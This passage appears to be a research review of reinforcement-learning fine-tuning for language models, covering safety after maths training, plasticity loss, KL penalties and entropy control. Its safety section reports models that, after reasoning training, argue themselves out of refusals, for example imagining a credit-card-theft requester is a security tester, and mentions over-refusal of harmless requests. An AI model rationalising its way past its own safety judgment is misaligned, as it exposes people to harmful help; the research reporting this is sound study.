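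Developers also have limited staff time, so work on one quality can leave less time for another. Tech Newsday's *Sam Altman admits GPT-5.2’s writing quality was “screwed up” by OpenAI* (2026) reports that users complained in January 2026 that GPT-5.2 was harder to read than the older GPT-4.5. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the company had put most of its effort into reasoning, coding and engineering. Search Engine Journal's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI “Screwed Up” GPT-5.2 Writing Quality* quotes his explanation that "sometimes we focus on one thing and neglect another". This explanation concerns priorities and doesn't establish that RL on reasoning damaged the writing. Altman expected later versions in the same series to write better.

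### Qualities that improve along the way

According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2*, the same model was more factually accurate, with 30% fewer responses containing errors than GPT-5.1 when both could search the web and reason at length. A comparison of two products can't isolate the cause, but a reward for correct answers could improve factual accuracy.

After Luo, Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-4B with GRPO on the five tasks, its score on MathVista, a visual maths benchmark, rose from 56.9% to 65.1%. Its score on RealWorldQA, which asks about everyday photographs, fell from 68.2% to 47.6%. The training included visual maths and geometry but nothing much like everyday photographs. An average over all benchmarks would show a moderate decline and hide both changes.

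### Safety after training on maths and code

Safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. Maths problems contain no such requests, so rewarding correct answers to them might not affect refusals. But it might instead teach the model to answer every prompt, including harmful ones.

Cho and colleagues tested six models trained with RLVR on maths or code. On average, the share of harmful answers to dangerous or hateful prompts fell by 3.2 percentage points. In two models trained by SFT on reasoning examples, the share rose by 24.75 points. Cho and colleagues conclude that RLVR maintains safety.

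The average hides a split. Pooling their results over all 1,418 prompts gives:

| Starting model | Harmful answers before | After RL | After SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 59.8% | 51.0% and 39.4% | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26.0% | 28.6% | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 14.5% | 16.9% (maths), 15.2% (code) | – |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 9.8% | 13.8% | 25.0% and 44.1% |

The whole improvement comes from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which gave harmful answers most of the time before RL. The other four models became slightly more harmful, by 0.6 to 4.0 points. Most of these changes are small enough to be noise, but on the largest set of prompts the 32-billion-parameter model went from 9.9% to 15.7%, which is unlikely to be due to chance. RL still did far less harm than SFT from the same starting model.

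Cho and colleagues' theory doesn't establish whether safety survives training. They prove that safety stays the same when it is statistically independent of success, but only for the training prompts, which were maths problems. Without independence, they prove that safety changes by at most the square root of the chi-squared divergence, another measure of distance between policies. If the reference model is right half the time and training removes all its mistakes, that limit is 100 percentage points, which allows any change in safety.

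Yong and Bach (2025) report much worse results in *Self-Jailbreaking*. They gave 313 harmful requests to reasoning models trained on harmless maths, science or code. The models gave unsafe answers less than 5% of the time before this training and 60% to 95% of the time after it. In many models, the reasoning raised objections to a request and then justified answering it anyway. When asked how to steal customers' credit card details from a shop, one model's reasoning included the possibility that the user was a security professional testing the shop's defences.

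Much of the gap between the two studies probably comes from how the models were trained. Most of the models Yong and Bach name were trained to imitate reasoning examples, the method that did the most damage in Cho and colleagues' tests. But Yong and Bach list models trained only with RL among those affected, so RL isn't clearly safe either. The scoring also differed, since Yong and Bach used a threshold of 2 on a scale from 1 (completely safe) to 5, while Cho and colleagues used a yes-or-no classifier.

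When Yong and Bach asked the models to classify the same requests, the models labelled 95–99% of them as unsafe. This suggests that the models' default behaviour had changed, rather than that they had lost the ability to recognise harm. Adding only 50 examples of safety reasoning to the training of s1.1-7B, an SFT model, was enough to bring its refusal rates above 95% on safety benchmarks while preserving its reasoning performance.

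*Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (2026) warns that continued training on safety can make a model refuse harmless requests. Its remedy includes a KL penalty that applies only to harmless prompts, which keeps the model close to its earlier behaviour on those prompts while letting it change its responses to harmful ones.

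## Is a heavily trained model harder to train on a new reward?

The safety examples that restored refusals in s1.1-7B gave the model responses to imitate, whereas RL on a new reward can only reinforce behaviour that appears in the model's own responses. If a heavily trained model learns slowly from a new reward, the wanted behaviour may have become too rare to reinforce, or the weights may have become harder to change (a loss of plasticity). A better prompt can help with the first problem by eliciting the behaviour more often, but it can't restore plasticity.

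### When every response earns the same reward

Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, prove that a prompt contributes almost nothing to training if the policy's responses to it nearly all earn the same reward. Let V be the average reward on one prompt. The size of its gradient with respect to the weights satisfies

‖∇V‖ ≤ 6 · L · γ · σ^(2/3)

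Here L is the response length in tokens, γ measures how much the network's logits change when its weights change, and σ is the standard deviation of the reward across the policy's own responses. The average reward doesn't appear in the bound, so the model learns as little from a prompt on which every response scores 0.3 as from one on which every response scores 1.

In the simplest case, one response earns a reward of 1, all others earn 0, and the policy produces the rewarded response with probability p. The average reward is p, and its derivative with respect to that response's logit is p(1 − p), which is also the variance of the reward. SFT on the same response minimizes −ln p, whose derivative with respect to the same logit has size 1 − p.

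| Probability of the good response | Size of the RL gradient | Size of the SFT gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 1% | 0.0099 | 0.99 |
| 0.01% | 0.0001 | 0.9999 |

SFT therefore changes the model most when the good response is rare, which is when RL barely changes it. For simple linear models, Razin and colleagues prove that the time RL needs grows at least in proportion to 1/σ², while the time SFT needs grows at most in proportion to ln(1/σ). If the probability of the good response drops from 1% to 0.01%, 1/σ² grows about a hundredfold, while ln(1/σ) about doubles.

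PPO maximizes a clipped substitute for the average reward, so the bound does not apply to it directly. Proposition 1 in the same paper closes the gap:

‖∇V_PPO − ∇V‖ ≤ (12 · L · γ / δ) · TV(π, π_old)

In this formula, δ is the clipping limit and π_old is the policy that generated the rollouts. TV is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two policies' probabilities. At the start of each round of updates, π and π_old are identical, so TV is zero and PPO's gradient equals the ordinary gradient. The policy usually changes little during a round, so if the ordinary gradient is close to zero, PPO's is too.

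GRPO partly compensates by dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards. One success among eight rollouts gets an advantage of +2.65, so a rare success gets a large weight. But the division doesn't help when a group has no successes, because standard implementations then set every advantage to zero, as *SCOPE-RL* (2026) notes.

### How often a group of eight carries no signal

Suppose a developer starts a second round of training in which a response earns 1 if it shows some new behaviour and 0 if it doesn't. If the model shows the behaviour with probability p, a group of eight rollouts carries no signal with probability p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸. The last column assumes 32 prompts per step:

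| How often the behaviour appears | Groups with no signal | Useful groups per step |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8% | 31.8 |
| 10% | 43.0% | 18.2 |
| 1% | 92.3% | 2.5 |
| 0.1% | 99.2% | 0.26 |
| 0.01% | 99.9% | 0.03 |

If the model shows the behaviour in 1% of responses, training is slow but possible. At 0.01%, a useful group appears about once in 39 steps. The table's figures also depend on the behaviour being equally common on every prompt. If the 1% comes from a few prompts on which the model shows the behaviour half the time, about 98% of groups provide no training signal.

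A collapsed policy is likely to be near the bottom of the table, unless its default output already scores well on the new reward. Razin and colleagues knew that near-deterministic policies were a special case of their theorem, but in 2023 they considered such policies unlikely in language models. Entropy collapse during RL with verifiable rewards has since made them common.

A KL penalty can still move the policy when groups provide no reward signal. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* describes training on 190 maths problems that a model had solved in either all or none of 512 attempts. The advantages vanished, so the penalty dominated the updates. If the heavily trained model is the new reference, those updates hold the policy at its collapsed starting point.

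More sampling wouldn't entirely solve the problem. Razin and colleagues ruled out sampling error by using classification tasks with few enough possible answers to compute the gradient exactly. They first trained each network to spread its probability over several labels for an input, then rewarded a label outside that set. RL failed to reach a high reward in a reasonable time, whereas SFT learned the new labels quickly.

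### Prompts and demonstrations

Training faster and sampling more randomly, the obvious remedies, both lowered the reward when Razin and colleagues trained a model on NarrativeQA, a set of questions about stories. The average training reward was 0.10 with ordinary RL, and between 0.01 and 0.08 with higher learning rates, higher temperatures or entropy bonuses.

A round of SFT before RL raised the reward to 0.54. When SFT used demonstrations for only 1% of the inputs and ran for 40% of the usual steps, RL still reached 96% of the reward it reached after full SFT. These were small, older models, but the same problem exists in current work. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) reports that RL on code and tool use can hardly proceed without SFT, because the base model rarely writes well-formed code or valid tool calls.

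Prompting can also make the rewarded behavior more common, without demonstrations. Suppose a model answers briefly 1% of the time by default and 50% of the time when prompted to be brief. Including that instruction during training cuts the share of groups without a signal from 92% to under 1%.

*Learning, Fast and Slow* (Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether rewriting the prompt during RL helps a model learn a puzzle it almost never solves at first. The model must find a route through a network from a hub with 25 branches, and only the exact route earns a reward. Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of 50 puzzles in 16 attempts each. With ordinary RL, the reward stayed near zero for about 250 steps. With the paper's method, Fast-Slow Training, it began to rise around step 50. This method alternates RL with rounds in which GPT-5.2 reads failed attempts and rewrites the prompt.

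The model may then depend on the prompt. On HoVer-hard, a set of claims to check against several documents, a model trained with Fast-Slow Training scored 21.2% with the rewritten prompt and 11.6% with the original one. A developer who wants the behaviour by default would need to train the model further without the prompt, but by then the behaviour would be common enough to reinforce.

Prompting also fails if the model can't follow the request, as when Yakovleva and colleagues asked their models to reason in JSON.

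### What loss of plasticity means

A model might learn slowly even when it has plenty of good examples. Researchers first reported more than two decades ago that neural networks can lose their ability to learn. Much of the later work comes from deep RL, where networks learn to play games or control simulated robots. *AltNet* (2025) describes how networks gradually lose the ability to fit changing targets, even within one task, and tend to overfit early experience (*primacy bias*). It notes that nobody has identified the precise cause.

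*Reward Inflation* (2026) includes a simple test of adaptation. A simulated robot spends a million steps learning to run forward, then the reward switches to running backward, and the paper measures how fast performance recovers. Over eight runs, performance recovered faster with a training change that increased rewards by 2%, though it was later similar with and without the change.

In deep RL, a policy's lack of variety in its actions may be connected to its loss of plasticity. Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) found in *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* that the spread of a PPO policy's actions significantly affects how much plasticity it loses. Their policies choose continuous actions, such as how hard to push a joint, so the result may not apply to text generation.

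### Longer pre-training

For language models, much of the evidence concerns pre-training. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with a billion parameters, saved at different points in pre-training. Each version was fine-tuned on the same instructions. The base model kept improving as pre-training continued. After fine-tuning, however, the version pre-trained on 3 trillion tokens scored about 3% lower on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, than the version pre-trained on 2.3 trillion. The 3-trillion-token version scored roughly the same as one pre-trained on half as many tokens.

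Springer and colleagues found that, in smaller models, adding the same amount of random noise to the weights or fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate did more damage after longer pre-training. This is partly a different problem from slow learning, because when they taught OLMo-1B to handle images, the longer-trained versions learned the new task just as well but lost more of their old skills. The effect did not appear in a 7-billion-parameter model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. They left RL to future work.

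Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, measured more directly how quickly models learn something new. They trained models with 5 million to 314 million parameters on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens per language, and repeated the cycle up to 48 times. After each cycle, they trained a copy of the model on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese, which was not one of the eight languages, and then discarded the copy. They measured learning speed by the area under the copy's loss curve, which is smaller when the loss falls sooner.

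At first, practice on other languages usually made Vietnamese easier to learn. Later the trend reversed. The reversal came after the first cycle for the two smallest models and after the seventh for a model with 83 million parameters. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues fitted its timing with

T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ · P^0.827

where T is the number of 5-billion-token language blocks and P is the number of parameters, leaving out the embedding table that converts tokens into vectors. Doubling the size of a model therefore delays the onset by a factor of about 1.8. The formula predicts an onset at 1.8 trillion tokens for a billion parameters and at about 9 trillion for 7 billion. Both figures are consistent with Springer and colleagues' results, but the larger one is for a model 22 times the size of any in the experiment.

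The changes were small, often around 1% of the area under the curve. They also appeared when the researchers mixed all eight languages, so abrupt switches between tasks can't be the only cause. Larger weights, inactive units and changes in attention accompanied the decline in some models, but none did so reliably. In the 53-million-parameter model, more than 95% of the units in one layer were nearly inactive, but in the 12-million-parameter model the share of such units did not keep rising even as the model continued to get worse.

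These experiments suggest that pre-training is a more likely source of this kind of plasticity loss than RL. If DeepSeek-R1-Zero's 5.3 million answers averaged 10,000 tokens each, its RL run would total 53 billion tokens, far below either predicted onset. But a token of RL might change a network differently from a token of pre-training, and neither study tested that.

### When SFT goes on too long before RL

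Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When RL Fails after SFT*, tested whether too much imitation makes later RL less effective. They trained EvoLM-4B on example maths solutions for either 2 or 32 passes through the data, then ran the same GRPO training on both versions. The table gives their average score on maths and other reasoning and knowledge tests:

| SFT before RL | Entropy before RL | Score before RL | Score after RL |
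|---|---|---|---|
| 2 passes | 0.184 | 9.1% | 17.0% |
| 32 passes | 0.024 | 10.0% | 14.9% |
| 32 passes, then both repairs | – | 5.4% | 17.5% |

The version with more SFT started with a slightly higher test score but gained 4.9 points, while the version with less SFT gained 7.9 and finished ahead. Choosing a starting model by its test score would therefore have led to a worse final result.

During RL, the 32-pass model's weights moved less than the 2-pass model's, even though its gradients were larger. Gradients that partly cancel from one step to the next could produce this pattern. Low entropy suggests a missing training signal, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the 32-pass model had the larger gradients.

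The first repair, *fusion*, averages the weights with those of the base model:

θ_fused = α · θ_SFT + (1 − α) · θ_base

Here θ stands for all the weights, and α = 0.5 worked best on average. The second repair finds the neurons that contribute most to overconfident token choices and resets them to their values in the base model. Fusion alone raised the score after RL from 14.9% to 17.0%, so it accounts for most of the recovery. The repaired model's gain of 12.1 points overstates the benefit, because the repairs first cut the score to 5.4%. Both repairs require a copy of the base model.

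Results on agent tasks were mixed. After RL, Qwen3-8B with long SFT completed 70.3% of simulated shop-assistant tasks, compared with 78.3% for the version with moderate SFT. On airline tasks, the version with long SFT did better, at 19.9% compared with 16.1%.

This experiment tested heavy SFT followed by RL on similar tasks. It shows that a narrow, overconfident model can be a poor starting point for RL, but it doesn't show that heavy RL causes the same damage. *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning* (2026) reports only limited plasticity loss in language models trained with SFT on several tasks in sequence, although later tasks were slightly harder to fit.

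### Reward learning that speeds up later learning

How a model earned its earlier rewards can also affect how fast it learns later. Schulz (2026) tested this in *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity*, using a design from animal learning research. Two identical copies of Qwen3-0.6B played a game in which they chose A or B twice. The first copy usually earned a reward for choosing B and then A, and rarely for anything else. The second copy received the same rewards in the same order, regardless of its own choices. After 64 updates, both copies learned a version of the game with new answer letters.

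The copy that had controlled its rewards learned faster in all eight pairs. On average, its expected reward, minus a small penalty for certain choices, improved by 4.0 percentage points more than the other copy's. On two of the four answer sequences it had to learn, it scored lower than the other copy before training but higher after four updates, so a prediction based on the scores before training would have been wrong.

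Schulz also trained reference copies with no reward learning. The copies with control improved by 3.8 points more than these did, and the copies without control by 0.6 points more, a difference small enough to be chance. Rewards that depended on the copies' answers therefore helped, while unrelated rewards did little harm.

The copies had also practised different answers, so a second experiment gave both copies in each pair the same answers and the same number of rewards. One copy was rewarded only for B-then-A, and the other for randomly chosen answers. The first copy learned a new three-step task faster in all 16 pairs, by 8.7 percentage points.

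This is evidence against the idea that RL on one reward always reduces plasticity. In the first experiment, the copies with control gave the rewarded answer in 4,039 of 4,096 plays, so they had almost completely collapsed onto it. They still learned the new game faster. The tests avoided the sampling problem because Schulz computed the RL gradient exactly in the first experiment and used SFT in the second.

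However, the training was short and reinforced a rule the model already followed. In a replication with other starting models, the advantage was only 0.6 points when the new task required the opposite sequence, too little to distinguish from zero. This result is hard to interpret because every copy had also practised that sequence in a separate game. Schulz suggests that noisy graders might slow later learning, but the experiments compared only rewards that depended on the answers with rewards that did not.

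### From one reward to another

Tiwari and colleagues ran the most direct test of heavy RL. They trained models with RL on either maths or physics, then gave each a new 400-step RL run on HoVer-hard. The physics-trained model reached 19.9% accuracy. RL from the base model peaked at 19.7% in another of their comparisons, so the physics training seems to have done little harm. The maths-trained model's accuracy fell to about 0% within 40 steps and stayed there.

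Tiwari and colleagues attribute the failure to lost plasticity, but a lack of reward signal would explain it equally well. The base model solves only about 2.5% of HoVer-hard problems. If every problem were equally hard, 18% of groups of eight attempts would contain a success, or about six of the 32 groups in each step. At an accuracy of 0.1%, a group with a success would appear only about once every four steps. A model whose accuracy falls to near zero early in training therefore has almost no chance of recovering, even if its weights are as easy to change as before.

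A model that had learned maths through Fast-Slow Training for the same number of steps did nearly as well on HoVer-hard as the base model. Fast-Slow Training also trains the weights with RL, so RL on maths does not always prevent later learning. The weights stay closer to the base model because the prompt carries part of the new skill.

In a second test, Tiwari and colleagues switched one model's task every 200 steps. After the model learned HoVer, an easier version of the fact-checking task, ordinary RL made little progress on CodeIO, which asks for a program's output. Accuracy rose from 18.5% to at most 21.1%. Rewriting the prompt once at the switch brought the final score to 34.2%.

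That recovery suggests the weights could still learn, but a good prompt raised the base model's CodeIO score from 22.8% to 30.2% without any training. Also, 200 steps may be too few for this task, since a separate RL run from the base model took 500 steps to reach 39.7%.

Other results from the same paper show no general decline. When HoVer was the last task, after 400 steps of training on physics and CodeIO, ordinary RL reached 49.0% on it and Fast-Slow Training reached 45.6%. In a sequence of six smaller tasks, ordinary RL learned each one within 100 steps, although it stopped at 80% on the last, where Fast-Slow Training reached 99.9%. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) likewise reports that RL on code was more stable when it came after RL on maths.

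The order of training can matter a lot. In *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery*, Cai, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on maths and open-ended chat in both orders, using a reward model to score the chat. When maths came first, the final chat score was 9.6 points lower than after RL on chat alone, but when chat came first, the final maths score was only 1.3 points lower than after RL on maths alone.

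Cai and colleagues link the difference to entropy, which usually fell during maths training and rose during chat training. The model trained on maths first had lower entropy throughout its chat training. A reward model rarely gives two different answers identical scores, so the difference is unlikely to come from groups whose scores are all equal and therefore provide no training signal. A narrow policy can still learn less from the reward model's scores. If all the answers in a group are nearly alike, GRPO scales up tiny differences in their scores, but it can't reinforce a much better answer that the policy never sampled.

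### An experiment that would separate the causes

Neither of these studies shows whether the maths training left the weights harder to change or just made useful responses rare. A clearer experiment would be to save copies of one model at several points during a long RL run on maths, then train each copy and the original model to be brief, using a fresh optimizer and several random seeds for each.

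Before this second round of RL, the researchers would use prompts or a few demonstrations to make brief answers equally common in every copy. If the heavily trained copies then learn as fast as the original, but learn more slowly without this preparation, the problem is that they produce too few brief answers for the new reward to reinforce.

A second test would train fresh copies by SFT on the same set of brief answers and compare how fast their loss falls, as Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues did with Vietnamese. SFT supplies the examples, so the copies don't have to find brief answers themselves. If the heavily trained copies learned more slowly in this test too, and still learned more slowly in RL after the preparation, that would be much stronger evidence of lost plasticity.

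## Can regularization keep a policy varied and adjustable?

A developer who expects to retrain a model later can try to keep it from narrowing. A KL penalty limits how far the policy moves from a reference model, and entropy control keeps its choice of tokens spread out. Other methods change the reward or the training examples so that the best policy is a varied one. Most papers on these methods measure accuracy, pass@k or variety. Very few test whether the resulting model still follows instructions, let alone whether it learns a new reward faster.

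### What a KL penalty costs

A KL penalty lowers the reward that a policy can earn, and the cost is greatest on hard problems. If the reference model solves a problem with probability p, and a correct answer earns 1, the optimal policy solves it with probability

p · exp(1/β) / (p · exp(1/β) + 1 − p)

| β | Reference model solves it 30% of the time | Reference model solves it 0.1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
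| 1 | 54% | 0.3% |
| 0.3 | 92% | 2.7% |
| 0.1 | over 99.9% | 96% |
| 0.05 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on competition maths with these values of β and found that performance fell as β rose. Developers also have a practical reason to drop the penalty, since it requires keeping a second model in memory. Hao and colleagues omit the penalty, citing evidence that training without it improves performance and broadens exploration.

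It is less clear what the penalty protects. It did not preserve variety in Kirk and colleagues' summaries or pass@128 in Yue and colleagues' runs, and it did not reliably prevent forgetting in Luo, Wang and colleagues' tests. The best evidence for it comes from Dierking and colleagues' DPO runs, where a higher β preserved steerability but not a balanced default.

The penalty can also keep training stable. Large runs often generate rollouts and update the policy in parallel, so the rollouts come from an older version of the policy. In Shah and colleagues' tests of this setup, a penalty with β = 0.005 stabilized runs that were unstable without it.

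### Which divergence, and how to estimate it

The usual penalty, KL(π ‖ π_ref), averages over the policy's own responses. The *forward* version, KL(π_ref ‖ π), averages over the reference model's responses, so it charges heavily for abandoning anything that the reference model does. GX-Chen and colleagues show that its optimum is

π*(y) = β · π_ref(y) / (Λ − r(y))

where Λ is a constant, larger than the highest reward, that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the reference model splits evenly between two answers with rewards of 1 and 0.9. At β = 0.001, the usual penalty makes the better answer about 10^43 times as likely as the other. The forward penalty makes it 200 times as likely. The weaker answer keeps about 0.5% of the probability and would appear in 8% of groups of 16 rollouts, often enough for later training to reinforce it.

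That difference matters a lot to anyone who wants to retrain the model, but in both cases the policy gives one answer almost every time. When rewards are equal, both penalties preserve the reference model's ratio between the answers. GX-Chen and colleagues therefore conclude that variety depends mainly on β, the rewards and the reference model, and less on the choice of divergence.

Training software can't compute either divergence exactly, so it estimates them from sampled tokens. Two estimators are common:

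K1 = ln(π / π_ref)

K3 = π_ref / π − 1 − ln(π_ref / π)

The earlier policy went from a 50/50 choice between factoring and the quadratic formula to factoring 90% of the time. K1 is 0.59 when this policy factors and −1.61 when it uses the formula. K3 is 0.14 and 2.39 in the same two cases. Weighted by how often the policy uses each method, both estimators average 0.37, the true divergence.

They can still have very different effects, depending on where the developer puts them. One option is to subtract the estimate from the reward, and the other is to add it to the loss, which the optimizer then differentiates directly. With K1 in the loss, the penalty has no effect on average. Raising the logit for factoring changes ln π by 0.1 per unit in the 90% of cases where the policy factors, and by −0.9 in the other 10%, and these cancel out. What remains is noise. Shah and colleagues tested all four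 combinations:

| Estimator | Subtracted from the reward | Added to the loss |
|---|---|---|
| K1 | Correct gradient, stable training | Zero average gradient, often unstable |
| K3 | Wrong gradient, partial or complete collapse | Forward KL for each token, stable training |

GRPO normally uses K3 in the loss, so many runs that supposedly used the ordinary KL penalty used something closer to the forward KL penalty. Using K1 in the reward instead gave better results. At β = 0.05, Qwen2.5-7B scored 6% higher in relative terms on maths, and 19% higher on college physics, chemistry and biology, which it had not trained on. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the gains were 16% and 4%. The science scores are a rare measurement of performance outside the reward, but they compare two forms of the penalty, so they don't show how either compares with no penalty. Some of the disappointing results for KL penalties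 may come from how the software applied them.

### Why an entropy bonus is hard to tune

The obvious way to prevent entropy collapse is to add an entropy bonus α · H to the objective, where α sets its size. At a single position, the best policy then gives each token a probability proportional to exp(r/α), where r is the token's reward. GX-Chen and colleagues point out that this exaggerates small differences in reward, as a weak KL penalty does.

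An entropy bonus also has no reference model that would favor sensible tokens over nonsense. Suppose only one token in a vocabulary of 150,000 leads to a correct answer. With an entropy coefficient of α = 0.1, the optimal policy picks that token only 13% of the time, because the others are so numerous. Halving α to 0.05 raises this to 99.97%.

Real training has a similar problem. Jin and colleagues note that a large coefficient on the entropy bonus makes entropy rise rapidly, while a small one has no effect. In *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning*, Cao, Bai and colleagues (2025) found that a plain bonus made entropy explode and the policy unstable.

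Jin and colleagues used an adaptive bonus to hold entropy near its starting value, which avoids having to choose a fixed coefficient. At each step the coefficient rises slightly if entropy is below the target and falls slightly if it is above, and the bonus applies only below the target. Cao and colleagues instead apply a KL penalty only to tokens where the policy has little entropy left. They also order the training problems, starting with those on which the model's answers mostly agree. Their method beat other entropy-based methods on reasoning benchmarks.

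### Clip-higher, Clip-Cov and KL-Cov

Other methods change which tokens the algorithm reinforces. *Clip-higher* raises the upper clipping limit, which lets the probability of rare tokens in correct answers increase more. It sets no target for entropy. In Jin and colleagues' runs with clip-higher, entropy rose faster with more updates per batch.

Clip-Cov and KL-Cov, both from Cui and colleagues, restrain tokens with a high covariance between log-probability and advantage. Clip-Cov ignores the updates for a small random share of these tokens. KL-Cov applies a KL penalty to the tokens with the highest covariance. verl's *Recipe* (2025), a documentation page for an open-source RL library, gives their average scores on seven maths benchmarks:

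| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.6% | 45.8% |
| Clip-higher | 38.8% | 47.2% |
| Clip-Cov | 40.4% | 50.3% |
| KL-Cov | 40.6% | 52.2% |

KL-Cov scored an average of 2.0 percentage points higher than GRPO at 7 billion parameters and 6.4 points higher at 32 billion. The gains at 32 billion were largest on the hardest tests, AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, at about 15 points each, though each test has only 30 problems. Clip-higher improved the larger model's AIME 2024 score by 14 points but lowered its MATH-500 score by 7.

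The gain at 7 billion parameters did not carry over to Jin and colleagues' experiments with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, where ordinary GRPO averaged 45.0%, Clip-Cov 45.0% and KL-Cov 43.5%. A cruder method, which ignored a small random subset of the tokens with positive advantages and computed no covariance, averaged 44.9%. Clip-Cov kept a higher pass@64, at 75.8% compared with 73.1%. Selecting tokens by covariance may therefore help preserve coverage, but accuracy doesn't seem to depend on it.

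Hao and colleagues, who found that this covariance barely predicts entropy changes, also criticize most interventions for adjusting only one or two of the four factors that shape an update's effect on entropy: clipping, the advantage, the token's probability and the entropy at its position. Some methods give larger advantages to tokens at high-entropy positions. This amplifies entropy changes in both directions, so once entropy starts to fall, it can fall faster than in ordinary GRPO. One such method in Jin and colleagues' comparison ended with slightly lower entropy than GRPO, yet its average accuracy of 45.5% was among the best. Hao and colleagues' method, STEER, predicts the entropy change from all four factors and gives less weight to tokens with very large predicted changes. They report that it gets better results than earlier methods on six maths and three coding benchmarks.

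### Steering entropy with rewards and punishments

Positive advantages tend to lower entropy and negative ones tend to raise it, so a developer can control entropy by changing the balance between them. Positive-Advantage Reweighting, from Jin and colleagues, multiplies the loss on tokens with positive advantages by a weight λ between 0 and 1. In the version that tracks entropy, λ falls by 0.05 whenever entropy is below 0.2 and otherwise rises by 0.05. Entropy stayed close to the 0.2 target, but average maths accuracy was only slightly higher than with GRPO (45.7% compared with 45.0%).

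Entrocraft, from Li and colleagues, discards every rollout with a positive advantage for an update if entropy is below a target range. If entropy is above the range, it discards those with negative advantages. The range falls from 0.6–0.7 at the start of training to 0.1–0.2 at the end, because most rollouts are correct late in training. Keeping entropy high at that point would mean discarding the correct ones and learning from very few wrong answers.

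They compared it with other methods on Qwen3-4B-Base, averaging over three maths benchmarks:

| Method | Accuracy | pass@32 |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 47.2% | 74.0% |
| Entropy bonus | 47.0% | 71.9% |
| Clip-higher | 47.4% | 75.5% |
| Clip-Cov | 48.2% | 71.7% |
| Entrocraft | 53.5% | 78.2% |

Entrocraft's gain over the baseline was 6.3 points with GRPO but only 2.4 with GSPO. Much of this difference comes from AMC23, a set of 40 problems, on which Entrocraft raised GRPO's score by 8 points and slightly lowered GSPO's.

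Controlling entropy seems to matter more in long runs. Clip-Cov led on MATH-500 after 300,000 training samples, with 79.7%, but its entropy then exploded and its score fell to 77.5% by 400,000 samples. Entrocraft's score kept rising over the same period. Clip-Cov's score on AIME 2025 also kept rising, so the entropy explosion did not hurt performance on both benchmarks.

### Rewarding rare correct answers

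Even perfect entropy control doesn't determine which answers a policy keeps, and a KL penalty leaves rare correct answers rare. GX-Chen and colleagues change the optimum with *Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation* (MARA). From the good responses in a batch, MARA takes the one that the reference model finds most likely as an anchor, z. Every good response y then earns

r(z) + β · (ln π_ref(z) − ln π_ref(y))

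and the others keep their usual reward. Suppose β = 0.1 and the reference model factors 15 times as often as it uses the quadratic formula. Counting each method as one response, the formula earns a bonus of 0.1 · ln 15, or 0.27, so its reward is 1.27 and factoring's is 1. At the optimum, the bonus multiplies the formula's odds by exp(0.27/0.1), which is 15. That exactly cancels its disadvantage, and the two become equally likely.

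On the task of picking 1 or 2 at random, ordinary training nearly always settled on one number. Many runs with MARA ended close to an even split, with rewards as high as before.

Results on open-ended chat were less clear. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B against a reward model and scored it with a different one on new prompts:

| Method | Score from the second reward model | Functionally distinct answers | Variety in meaning |
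|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 1.17 | 4.01 | 0.220 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 3.96 | 0.193 |
| MARA, usual penalty | 1.45 | 4.14 | 0.186 |
| MARA, forward penalty | 1.60 | 4.62 | 0.193 |

MARA improved quality, and its forward version also produced more distinct answers, but the answers still varied less in meaning than before RL. One reason may be that the formula compares exact texts. Suppose two correct solutions use the same method, but the wordier one has a log-probability 50 lower under the reference model. At β = 0.1, the wordier one gets a bonus of 5, which is five times the reward for being correct. MARA therefore suits short answers better than long ones.

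Inverse probability scaling, from Sinha and colleagues, works with outcomes instead of texts and needs no reference model. It divides each reward by the share of rollouts in the group that reached the same outcome. Suppose that 12 of 16 rollouts solve an equation correctly by factoring, 2 solve it with the formula and 2 fail, and that the software counts each method as an outcome. The scaled rewards are 1.33 for factoring, 8 for the formula and 0 for a failure. Their average over the group is 2, so factoring now has a negative advantage although it is correct. Training shifts probability toward the formula until the two are equally common. (In practice a lower limit on the share keeps the scaled rewards from becoming too large.)

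On HypoSpace, a benchmark of puzzles with several valid answers, Sinha and colleagues measured how many of the valid answers the trained model found:

| Task | GRPO | With inverse probability scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs | 16.0% | 43.9% |
| 3D structures | 31.6% | 90.0% |
| Boolean programs | 9.5% | 60.7% |

These are large gains, but the method needs outcomes that repeat within a group. If every rollout counts as a different outcome, as would happen with most essays, the scaling multiplies every reward by the same number, and GRPO's normalization cancels that factor. The results also depend on group size. On causal graphs, groups of 4 rollouts gave a recovery rate of only 17.6%, and larger groups gave between 26% and 44%, with no clear trend.

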